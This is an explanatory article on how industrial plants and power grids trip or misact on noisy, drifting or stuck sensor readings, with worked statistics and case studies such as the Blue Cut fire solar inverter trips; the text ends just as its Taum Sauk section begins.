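# Automatic action on false sensor readings in industrial and energy systems

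## From a sensor reading to an automatic action

Chemical plants, refineries, pipelines and power grids contain equipment that measures a physical quantity and acts on the reading without waiting for a person. A valve closes because a level reading is too high, or a generator disconnects because a frequency reading is too low. These readings can be wrong. Noise, the rapid random variation around a true value, can push a reading past a limit. Drift, a slow and lasting shift in the instrument, can keep readings wrong for months. A technician can connect a sensor badly, and an attacker can falsify its signal, which engineers call spoofing. Equipment that works as designed may then shut down a safe plant or let a dangerous one keep running.

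Much of this automation has no practical substitute. One reason is that people cannot reliably match the speed and regularity that many processes need, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency. Another reason is the number of measurements. A 2001 survey cited in the French Ministry of Ecology's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation* (2012) put the average French industrial site at about 2,000 sensors and the average oil and gas site at about 6,100.

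### One measurement, from tank to valve

Suppose that a pump is filling a fuel tank 10 metres high. The chain begins with a sensor, a device that responds to some physical property, and that property is often not the level itself. One common design measures the difference in pressure between the bottom and the top of the tank and works out the level from it:

level = pressure difference ÷ (density × gravity)

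The density in this formula is an assumption. If engineers calibrated the instrument for fuel at 750 kilograms per cubic metre and the tank now holds fuel at 700, the instrument shows a true level of 9.0 metres as 8.4 metres, even though it is not broken. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) reports similar problems at Norwegian oil and gas facilities, where liquid density varied but instruments relied on an assumed average.

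A transmitter then converts the measurement into a standard signal, typically an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps. Here 4 would stand for an empty tank, 20 for a full one and 12 for 5 metres. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes how a transmitter that detects an internal fault can force its output to zero or another value outside the valid range, which marks the measurement as untrustworthy. If the transmitter doesn't detect the fault, there is no such warning, and a faulty instrument that puts out a steady 12 milliamps looks the same as a healthy one on a half-full tank.

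The signal goes to a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer. The controller compares the reading with its instructions and sends a command to an actuator, in this case the valve on the tank's inlet. The sensor, controller and actuator form a control loop, which repeats at intervals ranging from milliseconds to minutes, according to NIST.

The operator's screen, which is connected to the controller, displays the level and lets operators change targets and settings. In the simplest arrangement, the displayed level comes from the same sensor and transmitter that feed the controller, so an operator checking the screen sees the same false level and has no independent reason to doubt it.

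Besides this loop, many hazardous plants have a second chain, the safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and valves or breakers. It is used only to bring the plant to a safe state, the condition (usually shut down) in which the risk of harm is acceptably low. Lundteigen stresses that the safety system should be independent, so that a fault in the ordinary control system does not stop it from working. Designers do not always keep the two separate. At a French chemical plant in 2009, one pressure transmitter was used for both regulation and protection, and workers restarted the unit while the transmitter was out for repair. Safety systems also often have several sensors for one quantity and act only when a set number of them agree, which is called voting.

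Power grids use the same chain with different hardware. A protective relay measures current and voltage on a line and, when they indicate a fault, signals a circuit breaker to open.

### Holding a setpoint and acting at a threshold

The ordinary controller on the tank works continuously. Operators give it a setpoint, the target value that it tries to hold, say 6 metres, and it keeps adjusting the inlet valve to close the gap between target and reading. The simplest rule is:

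valve opening = normal opening + K × (setpoint − reading)

K determines how strongly the controller reacts. If K is 10 percentage points per metre, a reading half a metre below the setpoint opens the valve by a further 5 percentage points. Many controllers add a term that keeps growing while any gap remains, which brings the reading all the way to the setpoint.

A protective action instead has a threshold, a measured value below which it does nothing and at which it acts in full. Lundteigen describes the usual pair, a "high" threshold that sounds an alarm for the operator and a "high high" threshold above it that closes a shutdown valve. On the example tank these might be 8.5 and 9 metres. Closing the valve is a trip, an automatic action that shuts down or disconnects equipment. Unlike the controller, the safety system does not then adjust the level, and a person normally has to reset it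 before the plant restarts.

Industry documents, including Lundteigen's chapter, often call the trip value a setpoint too. The distinction matters because the same sensor error affects the two differently. If a level reading is wrong by 10 centimetres, the controlled level shifts by about 10 centimetres. The same error can determine whether the plant runs or stops when the level is near the trip value, but it has no effect when the level is far from it.

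### Three kinds of failure

Engineers call a dangerous condition that requires a protective response a demand. A spurious trip is one that fires without a demand. In a missed demand, the protective action fails to fire when it is needed. The third failure occurs in continuous control, when a false value makes the controller act in the wrong direction. The table assumes the 6-metre setpoint and the 9-metre trip threshold.

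| Failure | Reading | True level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious trip | 9.2 m | 6.0 m | The safety system shuts the inlet valve on a tank with ample room. |
| Missed demand | 7.0 m | 9.2 m | The shutdown valve stays open and the tank fills toward overflow. |
| Controller steered the wrong way | 5.0 m | 6.0 m | The controller adds fuel until the reading is 6.0 m and the true level is 7.0 m. |

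The last row describes the least visible of the three cases. If a sensor reads one metre low, the controller holds the level one metre above its setpoint while the screen shows it on target. A sensor frozen at 5.0 metres is worse, because the gap between the reading and the setpoint never closes and the controller keeps feeding the tank until something else intervenes. A controller acting on a false reading can therefore create the demand that the safety system has to meet, and if both depend on the same sensor, the safety system fails to meet it.

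Not every missed demand starts with a reading. A valve can stick when the sensor and the logic have both worked.

Designers generally accept more unneeded activations to get fewer failures to act when action is needed. Lundteigen explains the principle of fail-safe design, under which a device moves to its safe state when it loses power or signal. For example, a spring shuts a valve. This causes more spurious trips, because a power failure stops production even when the process is running normally. The trade-off is sound where stopping is safe, but some chemical processes have to continue until a reaction is complete, because an early stop could let it run away, and a nuclear plant has to keep its cooling water moving. Lundteigen's plainest example is the car airbag. Its safe state is release, but a release in normal driving can make the driver lose control.

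### How often the sensor is at fault

The French ministry's study draws on ARIA, a database of industrial accidents. The analysts started with 20,329 accidents recorded up to the end of 2011 at French classified facilities (sites that the law regulates for their environmental risk). They searched the summaries for sensor-related keywords, then read the summaries and kept accidents that a sensor, or the lack of one, had triggered or made worse. A missing sensor counted only if the accident analysis explicitly cited its absence and the site planned to install one afterwards. This left 640 cases, about 3% of the total. The analysts then kept only the 345 cases from four sectors with more automation than average (chemicals and pharmaceuticals, food processing, refining, and metallurgy).

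The sensor was faulty in 57% of the 345 accidents. In the other 43%, about 150 cases, there was no suitable sensor, and one could have prevented the accident or reduced its effects. The study's sector-by-sector figures average 55% and 45%, so the split is accurate to within a few percentage points. A large share of these accidents came from having no measurement, which weakens the argument that plants would be safer if they relied less on sensors.

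Only some of the faulty cases are false readings in the narrow sense. The French Ministry of Ecology sorted them into sensors unsuited to their task, sensors that malfunctioned, and sensors that gave erroneous information, mostly because of drift or poor calibration. This last group made up 11% to 30%, depending on the sector. The true share of misleading readings is probably higher, because the malfunctions include clogged and jammed devices, which can also keep giving believable readings.

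Two patterns in the sample bear on automatic action. Level sensors figured in more than 20% of the accidents, and in refining, faulty sensors of level or position accounted for 39%. The analysts blame mechanical designs that wear, foul and jam. Sensor problems also clustered around shutdown and restart. The study measures this with an influence factor:

R = share in the specific sample ÷ (share in the complete sample + share in the specific sample)

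An R of 0.5 means no association. For shutdown and restart, R exceeded 0.75 in all four sectors, or more than three times the frequency expected from each sector's accidents as a whole. The ministry attributes this to companies specifying and adjusting sensors mainly for normal operation.

The ministry acknowledges that ARIA leaves out nuclear incidents and workplace accidents, and that its summaries often lack the technical cause of a sensor fault, the type of device or the state of its maintenance. It also notes that reporting varies between sectors, partly because inspectors watch the most hazardous sites more closely. The sample includes accidents in which a person read the gauge and made the wrong decision, so it does not measure how often automatic equipment acts on a false value. An accident database also cannot show how many spurious trips caused no harm beyond lost production.

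The study cites OREDA, a project through which oil companies pool reliability data, to compare the weakness of each link in the chain. At the facilities of ten international petroleum groups between 1981 and 2009, sensors caused 42% of control and safety malfunctions, actuators such as valves caused 50%, and the logic between them caused 8%. These are shares of all malfunctions, not failure rates per device. The figure for logic also rests on little data, since the panel covered only 10 models of logic unit, compared with 987 sensor models and 907 valve models.

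The French Ministry of Ecology's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation* also supports the ranking of logic below sensors. Its second part, which covers control logic and control rooms, links 1% of industrial accidents to that stage, compared with 3% for sensors. The stage includes human supervision, and operator mistakes outnumbered failed components within it.

Newer figures come from a Norwegian handbook by Ottermo and colleagues, based on maintenance records from 54 oil and gas facilities. They separate dangerous failures, in which a device would not respond to a demand, from "safe" failures, which cause a spurious operation or leave the device in its safe state. For level transmitters, they estimate 4.2 safe and 6.3 dangerous failures per million hours of operation. Automatic self-checks reveal about 70% of the dangerous failures, leaving 1.9 per million hours hidden until a test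 or a real demand. At these rates, a plant with 100 level transmitters would have three or four safe failures and one or two hidden dangerous ones a year.

A hidden failure does harm only if a demand arrives before the next test. For a single device that maintenance staff test completely at regular intervals, the handbook's formula reduces to:

probability of failure on demand ≈ hidden failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

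The formula divides by two because a fault that arises at a random moment goes undiscovered for half the test interval on average. With yearly tests, the result for one level transmitter is about 0.008, or one missed demand in 120, not counting failures of the logic or the valve.

The estimate of 1.9 is based on 57 hidden failures among 542 transmitters at nine of the facilities. It is nearly double the 1.0 in the handbook's 2013 edition, a rise that Ottermo and colleagues attribute mainly to more data and the difficulty of measuring level, not to worse equipment. The rate for pressure transmitters is much lower, at 0.48 per million hours. Field data on control logic remained so limited that the handbook relies heavily on expert judgement, so it adds little support for OREDA's 8%.

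Grid operators keep a more direct count of protective actions that go wrong, which they call misoperations. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) calculates the misoperation rate as the number of misoperations divided by the total number of protection system operations. WECC, the reliability body for the western North American grid, reported a rate of 4.55% for 2024, the lowest in five years, in its *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025). In the last quarter of 2025, WECC recorded 53 misoperations against 1,223 operations. Six of the 53 were failures to trip, or slow trips, during a real fault. WECC treats these as more severe because the fault stays on the system until more distant equipment clears it. Across the North American data, Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that unnecessary trips were by far the largest category of misoperation.

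WECC attributes 41% of the 2024 misoperations to incorrect settings and 14% to relay failures. False measurements are not the leading cause of these events. A relay with a wrong setting can trip a healthy line even when its reading is accurate.

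## How noise crosses a threshold

A protective trip system repeatedly compares a reading with its threshold, often once a second or faster, and a single false crossing can shut the plant down. Even a tiny chance of error in each comparison can therefore cause frequent false trips.

Take the fuel tank again, with its trip threshold at 9 metres. Suppose that operators who need more storage raise the setpoint to 8.4 metres, and that turbulence from the pump scatters the readings around the true level. Engineers usually start by assuming Gaussian noise, which follows the familiar bell curve. The standard deviation, σ, measures the width of the curve, and about two thirds of readings fall within one σ of the true value. If σ is 15 centimetres here, the threshold lies 60 centimetres, or 4σ, above the true level. The chance that a single sample exceeds it is:

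P(reading > threshold) = Q(4) ≈ 0.0000317

Q(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies more than z standard deviations above its centre. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one sample a second gives:

86,400 × 0.0000317 ≈ 2.7 false crossings a day

This assumes that the samples are independent, meaning that the error in one sample gives no information about the error in the next. On the same assumption, the result changes very quickly with the distance to the threshold:

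| Distance from true value to threshold | Chance per sample | False crossings at one sample a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 1.3 in 1,000 | 117 a day |
| 4σ | 3.2 in 100,000 | 2.7 a day |
| 5σ | 2.9 in 10 million | one every 40 days |
| 6σ | 1 in a billion | one every 32 years |

Moving the threshold from 4σ to 6σ reduces false trips, but it puts the tank's trip at 9.3 metres, which leaves less room before the tank overflows. It also slows the response to a real fault. *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Adnan, 2013) calculated this delay for a fault that raises the average reading by two standard deviations of the normal readings and widens the scatter. On average, the alarm came 2.2 samples after the fault with the threshold at 3σ and 14 samples after it at 5σ.

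The same steepness makes the estimate sensitive to errors in the assumed noise. If the noise on the tank is 25% larger than the engineers believed, the threshold is 3.2σ away instead of 4σ, and false crossings rise from 2.7 a day to 59. The noise may also not follow a bell curve. In *Not all process noise is random*, published in Control Global, the process engineer Russell Rhinehart gives the example of pressure pulses in a pipe, which can disturb a reading further in one direction than in the other. A calculation that assumes symmetric noise then gives the wrong rate of crossings on the side where the trip is set.

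### Several crossings in a row

A designer can require several consecutive samples above the threshold instead of moving it. If the samples are independent, the probabilities of each one exceeding the threshold multiply. For three in a row the chance is 0.0000317 cubed, about 3 in 100 trillion, and the expected rate of false trips falls from 2.7 a day to one in a million years. The trip would respond to a sustained rise only two seconds later.

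Very few plants get anything like this improvement, because their noise persists from one sample to the next. Whatever pushed the reading up is often still there a second later. Rhinehart lists pulsing piston pumps, sticking valves, slight variations between batches of raw material, and clouds passing over outdoor equipment. Some noise also persists because of the instrument itself. A thermowell, the metal sleeve that protects a temperature sensor, responds slowly and so spreads each disturbance over several samples.

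A standard model of such noise makes each error a fraction ρ (the correlation) of the previous one, plus a fresh random part:

next error = ρ × current error + fresh noise

The correlation, ρ, depends on how often the controller samples. For this kind of noise, *The hidden cost of correlated noise* gives a relation equivalent to ρ = exp(−sampling interval ÷ correlation time), where the correlation time is how long a disturbance typically lasts. With one sample a second and a correlation time of 9.5 seconds, ρ is 0.9.

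Readings above the 4σ threshold average 4.2σ. After one such reading, the next will therefore be around 0.9 × 4.2 = 3.8σ, plus fresh noise with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44σ. A small positive value of that noise is enough to keep the reading above 4σ. Across all possible values, the chance of this is about one in three, compared with 1 in 32,000 for independent readings. The chance that the next two readings both stay above the threshold is about 13.5%.

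Correlation between samples also makes averaging less effective. The mean of four independent samples has half the noise of a single sample, so a threshold at 4σ is 8 standard deviations away for the mean. When ρ is 0.9, the four samples have nearly the same error, and averaging them reduces the noise by only 6%.

| Rule for tripping (threshold at 4σ, one sample a second) | Independent noise | Correlated noise, ρ = 0.9 |
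|---|---|---|
| One sample above the threshold | 2.7 a day | 2.7 a day |
| Three consecutive samples above it | one in a million years | one every 3 days |
| Average of the last four samples above it | one in 50 million years | 0.9 a day |

These figures count every sample, run of three or average that meets the rule. Correlated noise causes somewhat fewer separate trips than the figures show, because one long excursion can meet the rule several times. The three-sample rule cuts the count for correlated noise by a factor of about seven, compared with the factor of a billion calculated for independent samples.

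Correlation makes false crossings bunch together, so persistent noise produces fewer false episodes, but each one lasts longer. In *Probability Bounds for False Alarm Analysis of Fault Detection Systems*, Hu and Seiler studied an aircraft monitor that takes 100 samples a second and raises an alarm on any single sample beyond its limit. With the chance of error per sample fixed at 1 in 100 billion, the chance of at least one false alarm in an hour fell from 3.6 in a million with independent noise to 0.14 in a million when the correlation ρ was 0.999. (They have since acknowledged an error in the paper's main theorem, but these figures come from a separate, established method.) This bunching helps a device that acts on a single sample, but it hurts one that relies on a short delay to distinguish noise from real danger.

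Data from hospital monitors give some idea of how well delays work on real signals. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) reviews an intensive care study in which a 14-second delay removed half of the false alarms and a 19-second delay removed 67%. In another dataset, from trauma resuscitation, a 2-second delay would have removed 25% of 316,688 alarms and a 5-second delay 49%. These results are an imperfect guide to equipment such as fuel tanks, because patients move and dislodge their sensors, and the trauma figures may include some real but brief problems. Still, the reductions are much smaller than multiplying independent probabilities would suggest.

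A delay works well when it lasts longer than the disturbance. If the controller on the tank compares samples taken 30 seconds apart, the correlation between them drops to 0.04 and the three-sample rule recovers nearly all of its expected benefit, but it then needs at least a minute to confirm a real rise. Rhinehart prefers to remove the disturbance at its source, for instance with a damper on the pump or better blending of the feed.

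### What filters, delays and deadbands cost

A filter replaces each raw reading with a combination of recent ones. The simplest is the moving average. In one of Adnan's simulations, with a fixed threshold and independent noise, 39 samples from normal operation and 263 from a fault fell on the wrong side of the threshold. An eight-sample moving average reduced these counts to 0 and 31, but the alarm came six seconds late because the first few faulty readings were averaged with older, normal ones.

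Two other common filters are the first-order filter, which gives readings progressively less weight as they age, and the median filter, which takes the middle value of the last three readings. The median filter discards a single absurd value, such as a spike from a motor starting nearby, before the comparison with the threshold. According to Rhinehart, it adds about one sample of delay on average. A first-order filter strong enough to suppress the same spike would probably lag much more. A median of three fails, however, if the bad value lasts for two samples.

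Filters also make successive samples correlated. Two successive eight-sample averages share seven readings, so they tend to be wrong together even when the raw noise is independent. Adnan criticizes earlier work for treating filtered samples as independent. If a designer adds a three-in-a-row rule after a filter, the rule gives much less protection than multiplying the individual probabilities would suggest.

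A time delay, or on-delay, holds back the alarm or trip until the reading has stayed beyond the threshold for a set time. Its true cost is often more than the number on the setting. Noise can push a reading back below the threshold during a real fault, and the count then starts again. Adnan calculated the effect for the same simulated fault as before, with the threshold placed so that false and missed alarms were equally common:

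| Consecutive samples required | Share of time in the wrong state | Average delay in samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.8% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 6.4% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 2.6% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 7.7 |

If every faulty reading had stayed above the threshold, the five-sample rule would have responded four samples after the first faulty reading, but it took almost twice as long. The error rates are high because the simulated fault was small compared with the noise, and they would be even higher with correlated samples.

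Whether a delay is safe depends on how fast the danger develops. If the tank fills at 2 centimetres a minute, a 60-second delay uses up 2 centimetres of spare height, which hardly matters. A runaway reaction may become dangerous in less than a minute. *Alarm Limits, Deadbands and Chattering* (Naghoosi, 2011) lists the alarm delays that industry standards recommend as starting values: 60 seconds for temperature and level, and 15 seconds for flow and pressure. Cumulative-sum tests, which add up small deviations over time, offer a different compromise between speed and false alarms.

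A deadband keeps an alarm on until the reading has moved back past the threshold by a set amount. The recommended deadband for level in Naghoosi's list is 5%, so on a 10-metre tank the alarm at 8.5 metres would not clear until the reading fell to 8.0 metres.

With the true level at 8.4 metres and independent noise of 15 centimetres, about a quarter of all samples exceed the 8.5-metre alarm threshold. Without a deadband, a new alarm would start about every five seconds, a pattern engineers call chattering. With the half-metre deadband, a new alarm starts only about every four and a half minutes, but the alarm is on 98.5% of the time even though the true level never reaches the threshold. Naghoosi warns against applying one rule to every measurement because each has its own noise.

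The deadband has no effect on the first false crossing. For an alarm this may be acceptable, because the main nuisance is the repetition. A spurious trip does its damage the first time, so reducing spurious trips requires distance from the limit, filtering or delay. The deadband does not slow the detection of a real fault. In Adnan's calculations, widening it sometimes made detection slightly faster, but only because the alarm was more often already on by mistake when the fault began. An off-delay, which the OPC Foundation describes in its standard for exchanging industrial data, has a similar purpose to the deadband and keeps an alarm active when the reading dips below the limit only briefly.

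### How many trips are justified

False crossings matter more when real emergencies are rare. Suppose that a plant has one real emergency in ten years, that its protective system responds correctly to it, and that the system also trips falsely once a year. Over ten years there will be one justified trip and ten false ones:

share of trips that are justified = real ÷ (real + false) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10) ≈ 9%

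If a plant has one real emergency every ten years, a system that catches every emergency but trips falsely once a year is wrong about ten times out of eleven when it acts. This is a base-rate effect: the share of correct trips is low mostly because real emergencies are rare. Better detection cannot raise that share, because the system already detects every emergency. Cutting false trips to one every ten years would raise it to 50%. At 2.7 false crossings a day, there would be about 10,000 false crossings for each real emergency.

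A low error rate per decision can still produce frequent false alarms. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), which evaluates detectors for tampering in industrial plants, converts false-positive rates into false alarms per day. A detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day, so a rate of 0.1% produces about three false alarms a day and 1% produces about 29. False trips also add up across a plant's many protective functions. If 100 of them each trip falsely once a century, the plant averages one false trip a year.

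When only 9% of trips are genuine, a person who learns only that the system has tripped should expect a false alarm. The trip may still be well designed, because whether to act on a doubtful reading depends on the consequences of tripping needlessly and of failing to trip when needed.

### The Blue Cut fire

The calculations so far cover noise that is always present, but some of the most damaging false crossings come from short, severe disturbances that corrupt every sample while they last. One such disturbance affected solar farms across southern California on 16 August 2016.

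The Blue Cut fire started in the Cajon Pass at 10:36 that morning and moved towards a corridor of high-voltage lines. According to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), it caused 15 faults on those lines by the end of the day. (NERC sets and enforces reliability standards for the North American grid.) Protective relays cleared every fault normally, but four of the faults made solar farms stop producing. The one at 11:45 was by far the worst, with a loss of 1,178 megawatts. The farms' own equipment had reacted to the disturbance, although none of the farms had lost its connection to the grid. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018) reports that investigators gathered data from 26 solar developments with inverters from ten manufacturers.

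An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into alternating current that matches the grid. To do this, it has to follow the grid's voltage wave, which repeats 60 times a second in North America. A control circuit called a phase-locked loop tracks the wave's position and calculates its frequency from how fast that position advances. This calculation depends on the wave having a regular shape.

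At 11:45 two conductors of a 500-kilovolt line short-circuited for about 42 milliseconds. A fault like this distorts the voltage wave and can cause an abrupt shift in its position, called a phase jump. As a simplified example, a 60 Hz wave normally advances 216 degrees of its cycle in 10 milliseconds. If a fault knocks it back 11 degrees during that time, it advances only 205 degrees, which corresponds to a frequency of 57 Hz. The generators on the grid have not slowed down, but a device that measures frequency from only those 10 milliseconds of voltage cannot distinguish the phase jump from a real slowdown.

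One manufacturer's inverters were set to trip within 10 milliseconds at 57 Hz or below, and they accounted for about 700 megawatts of the loss. The lowest frequency recorded on the western grid during the event was 59.867 Hz. That dip came with the sudden loss of solar generation, so the false low-frequency readings helped to cause a real but much smaller fall in frequency. The manufacturers later played recordings of the fault into their inverters, and one model again calculated a frequency close to the 57 Hz threshold.

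About 450 more megawatts were lost because most inverters stopped feeding in current whenever the voltage left the range of 90% to 110% of normal, and resumed when it recovered. NERC calls this momentary cessation. The voltage really was low in this case, and the output came back over about two minutes. A further 100 megawatts tripped on excess direct current, for reasons the manufacturers had not established when NERC published its report. The three figures are rounded and add up to slightly more than the total. The total may be too low, because the utility's system recorded output only about every four seconds.

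The 10-millisecond setting came from a misreading of a rule. NERC's standard PRC-024-2 sets how far frequency and voltage must depart from normal, and for how long, before a generator's protection may disconnect it. Staying connected through a shorter or smaller disturbance is called ride-through. For the western grid, the standard's table listed 0.75 seconds at 57.3 Hz and "instantaneous trip" at 57.0 Hz. Many manufacturers concluded that their inverters had to trip at once. NERC held that a generator may trip at that frequency to protect its equipment but does not have to. Conflicting rules added to the confusion, because solar developers needed inverters with a safety certification based on a standard for small generators on local networks, and that standard had long favoured quick disconnection.

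The manufacturer agreed to add a delay of five seconds before a low-frequency trip and two seconds before a high-frequency trip. The five-second delay is over 100 times as long as the fault, which lasted 40 milliseconds. A rule requiring three consecutive readings within 10 milliseconds would have achieved little, because the fault could have corrupted all three. The drawback of the longer delay is that an inverter now stays connected for five seconds if the frequency really does fall below 57 Hz.

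After Blue Cut, the utility and the grid operator knew what to look for, and they found that line faults had interrupted solar output eleven times between August 2016 and May 2017, with losses from 30 to 1,178 megawatts. NERC sent an alert to generator owners in June 2017. According to the replies, which NERC summarised the following year, more than 6,200 megawatts of solar capacity, 37% of the capacity reported, was susceptible to the frequency error.

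### The Canyon 2 fire

On 9 October 2017 another fire, Canyon 2, caused two line faults east of Los Angeles within about two minutes. Solar output fell by 682 megawatts after the first and 937 megawatts after the second, but this time no inverter tripped on frequency, according to NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018). By then the manufacturer had installed the delay on over 97% of its transmission-connected inverters in the Californian operator's area. This is good evidence that the delay worked, because both faults were short circuits between two conductors, like the worst fault at Blue Cut.

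Most of the inverters that tripped did so on overvoltage, for a reason very similar to the earlier one. The voltage limits in PRC-024-2 refer to a root-mean-square value, a kind of average over the whole wave. Some manufacturers compared those limits with raw measurements their inverters took thousands of times a second. In one recording, the voltage stood above 110% of its normal peak for only 1.7 milliseconds, a tenth of a cycle, and above 140% for one millisecond. The table in the standard again gave "instantaneous trip" for voltages of 120% or more, and owners again took this to mean that inverters had to trip. Some still read it that way in their replies to NERC after Canyon 2, despite the correction in the Blue Cut report.

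The spikes probably existed at the inverters' terminals, so they were not false in the same sense as the 57 Hz reading. The error was comparing a momentary value with a threshold meant for an average. In the 2025 Iberian blackout, by contrast, voltage across the grid really was high when generators disconnected.

Some manufacturers defended the trips as protection against damage from the spikes. NERC replied that the circuit breaker takes at least two to three cycles (33 to 50 milliseconds) to open, while the spikes lasted less than a quarter of a cycle. Any damage happens before the breaker opens, so the trip disconnects the inverter without protecting it from the spike. Other components, called surge arresters, protect equipment from spikes this short.

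The source of the spikes was less clear. Transmission owners did not see such high voltages where the solar farms connect to the grid. NERC suspected that capacitors inside the farms, which support the local voltage, pushed it too high for an instant when the fault cleared and the inverters were still not feeding in current. If so, the inverters' momentary cessation in response to low voltage helped create the high voltage that tripped them. NERC called for detailed simulations to test this.

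One manufacturer's inverters also detected current flowing backwards into the panels and classed it as a major fault, which a person had to reset at the inverter. These inverters stayed off for 81 minutes on average. NERC recommended that inverters compare only filtered voltage with the limits in PRC-024-2, and that any protection against shorter spikes use a much higher threshold based on what the equipment can withstand.

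## Drifting, stuck and disconnected sensors

Filters and delays help with errors that come and go, but not with a steady error. If a hundred readings are all half a metre too low, their average is also half a metre too low. A steady error can go unnoticed as long as the reading moves roughly as operators expect and stays in its normal range.

### How a believable reading goes wrong

Technicians calibrate a sensor by applying known inputs and adjusting the output until it matches. Afterwards the output can drift in two basic ways, which a simple equation separates:

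reading = zero error + gain × true value

A perfect sensor has a zero error of 0 and a gain of 1. A zero shift adds the same amount to every reading. A span shift changes the gain, so the error grows with the quantity measured. If the gain of the fuel tank's level sensor falls to 0.95, the reading is 15 centimetres low at a true level of 3 metres and 45 centimetres low at 9 metres, the trip threshold. A technician who checks the sensor against a dipstick in a nearly empty tank will see only a small error. An instrument calibrated for the wrong liquid density has the same kind of error from the start.

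Real sensors can combine several errors. FERC, the US energy regulator, appointed three engineers to explain why a reservoir's dam in Missouri failed. Their report, *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006), describes laboratory tests on two pressure sensors that had measured the reservoir's water level. One sensor read about 7.9 feet too high and the other about 0.9 feet too high across the whole range, which is a zero shift. The plant's software subtracted a fixed amount from each reading to compensate, but these amounts were about 1.5 feet larger than the errors found in the tests. They made the displayed level too low, unless someone had chosen them because the sensors hung higher than the design specified.

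The first sensor also responded to temperature. At constant pressure, it showed about 7 feet more water below 5°C than above 20°C. The owner, AmerenUE, replied that this shift seemed to appear only under the abrupt temperature changes in the laboratory.

Dirt, wear and ice more often stop a reading from changing. Many instruments connect to the process through a sensing line, a narrow tube that transmits the pressure. If sludge or ice plugs the tube, the fluid between the plug and the instrument can stay at the old pressure, so the instrument keeps showing a normal value after the process has changed. A jammed float has the same effect. Control Global's *Process sensor cyber issues have contributed to catastrophic events* (2017), an opinion piece by the security consultant Joe Weiss, points out that software that monitors only a plant's data network cannot detect drift or plugged lines.

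Cold weather can disable several instruments at once, which is a form of common-cause failure. Altmann (2026), in *Freezing weather disrupts water-level instruments at Arkansas Nuclear One*, reports that all four level transmitters on a refuelling water tank froze at the plant's Unit 2. Their electric heating was off because someone had removed a fuse. If the reactor had then lost coolant, the emergency cooling system could not have made an automatic switch that depended on the tank level. The event happened between September 1979, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned all plants about frozen lines, and an August 1981 memorandum on better freeze protection. Altmann's account is secondhand and was written about 45 years after the event, so its details deserve less weight than the findings of an accident investigation.

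An instrument can also work correctly but measure the wrong thing. A pressure sensor that has slipped upward in a reservoir correctly measures the smaller weight of water above it. A sensing line on a disused pipe transmits the pressure in that pipe. Recalibrating the instrument in a workshop would not reveal either fault.

### Why a threshold cannot detect these errors

A trip only compares the reading with a set limit, so a false level reading of 8.4 metres has the same effect as a true one. Detecting the error requires more information, such as a second measurement, the flow in and out of the tank, or a person looking at the liquid.

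Errors on the dangerous side also tend to last longer, because drift away from the trip threshold has no visible effect until a test or a real emergency. Drift towards the threshold eventually trips the plant, and someone investigates. Maintenance therefore removes more of the harmless errors than the dangerous ones. Retraining a controller on historical data may not help, because the controller can learn to treat drifted readings as normal.

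### The margin for measurement error

Engineers allow for measurement error by placing the threshold some distance below the level that is actually dangerous:

highest safe threshold = safe limit − further rise after the trip − measurement error

The further rise is what happens while the logic responds and the valve closes. The measurement error has several sources, and a common way to combine them is to take the square root of the sum of their squares:

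measurement error = √(calibration error² + temperature error² + drift²)

This gives a smaller total than simply adding the errors, on the reasoning that independent errors are unlikely to reach their maximum in the same direction at once.

Suppose the fuel tank is safe up to 9.5 metres and the level rises another 10 centimetres after a trip. Calibration and temperature can each cause an error of up to 10 centimetres, and the sensor can drift by up to 2 centimetres a month.

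| Months since calibration | Possible drift | Combined error | Highest safe threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 cm | 14 cm | 9.26 m |
| 12 | 24 cm | 28 cm | 9.12 m |
| 18 | 36 cm | 39 cm | 9.01 m |
| 24 | 48 cm | 50 cm | 8.90 m |

With yearly calibration, a trip at 9.0 metres has 12 centimetres to spare. If the maintenance department postpones calibration, drift uses up that margin after about a year and a half, with no change on the operator's screen. The result also depends on how the errors are combined. Simply adding them gives 44 centimetres after one year and a highest safe threshold of 8.96 metres, so the 9.0-metre trip would already be too high. Addition is the more cautious choice when drift always goes the same way, because such drift is hard to treat as random.

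A larger margin reduces the usable height of the tank and brings the threshold closer to the normal operating level, where noise causes more spurious trips. It also covers only the errors that the designers anticipated. For example, if the tank holds fuel at 700 kilograms per cubic metre and the sensor is calibrated for 750, the 9.0-metre trip fires at a true level of 9.64 metres, which is above the safe limit even before the sensor drifts.

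In the five accidents below, the difference between reading and reality was larger than any ordinary allowance.

| Accident | True value | Reading | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taum Sauk, Missouri, 2005 | Water at about 1,597.7 ft | 1,593.7 ft | Pumping continued | The dam failed |
| Texas City, Texas, 2005 | Liquid 158 ft up a tower | 7.9 ft and falling | No automatic shutdown existed, and operators kept feeding the tower | An explosion killed 15 people |
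| Buncefield, England, 2005 | Tank overflowing | Stuck below full | Filling continued | Explosion and fire destroyed the terminal |
| French refinery, 2009 | About 15 m of petrol | 11.1 m | Filling continued despite an alarm | 10 cubic metres spilled |
| Merrimack Valley, Massachusetts, 2018 | Gas pressure far above normal | Falling pressure in an abandoned pipe | Regulators opened fully | Fires and explosions killed one person |

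### Taum Sauk

The Taum Sauk plant stores energy by pumping water into a hilltop reservoir when demand for electricity is low. The reservoir had no spillway to carry away excess water, so its safety depended on stopping the pumps in time.

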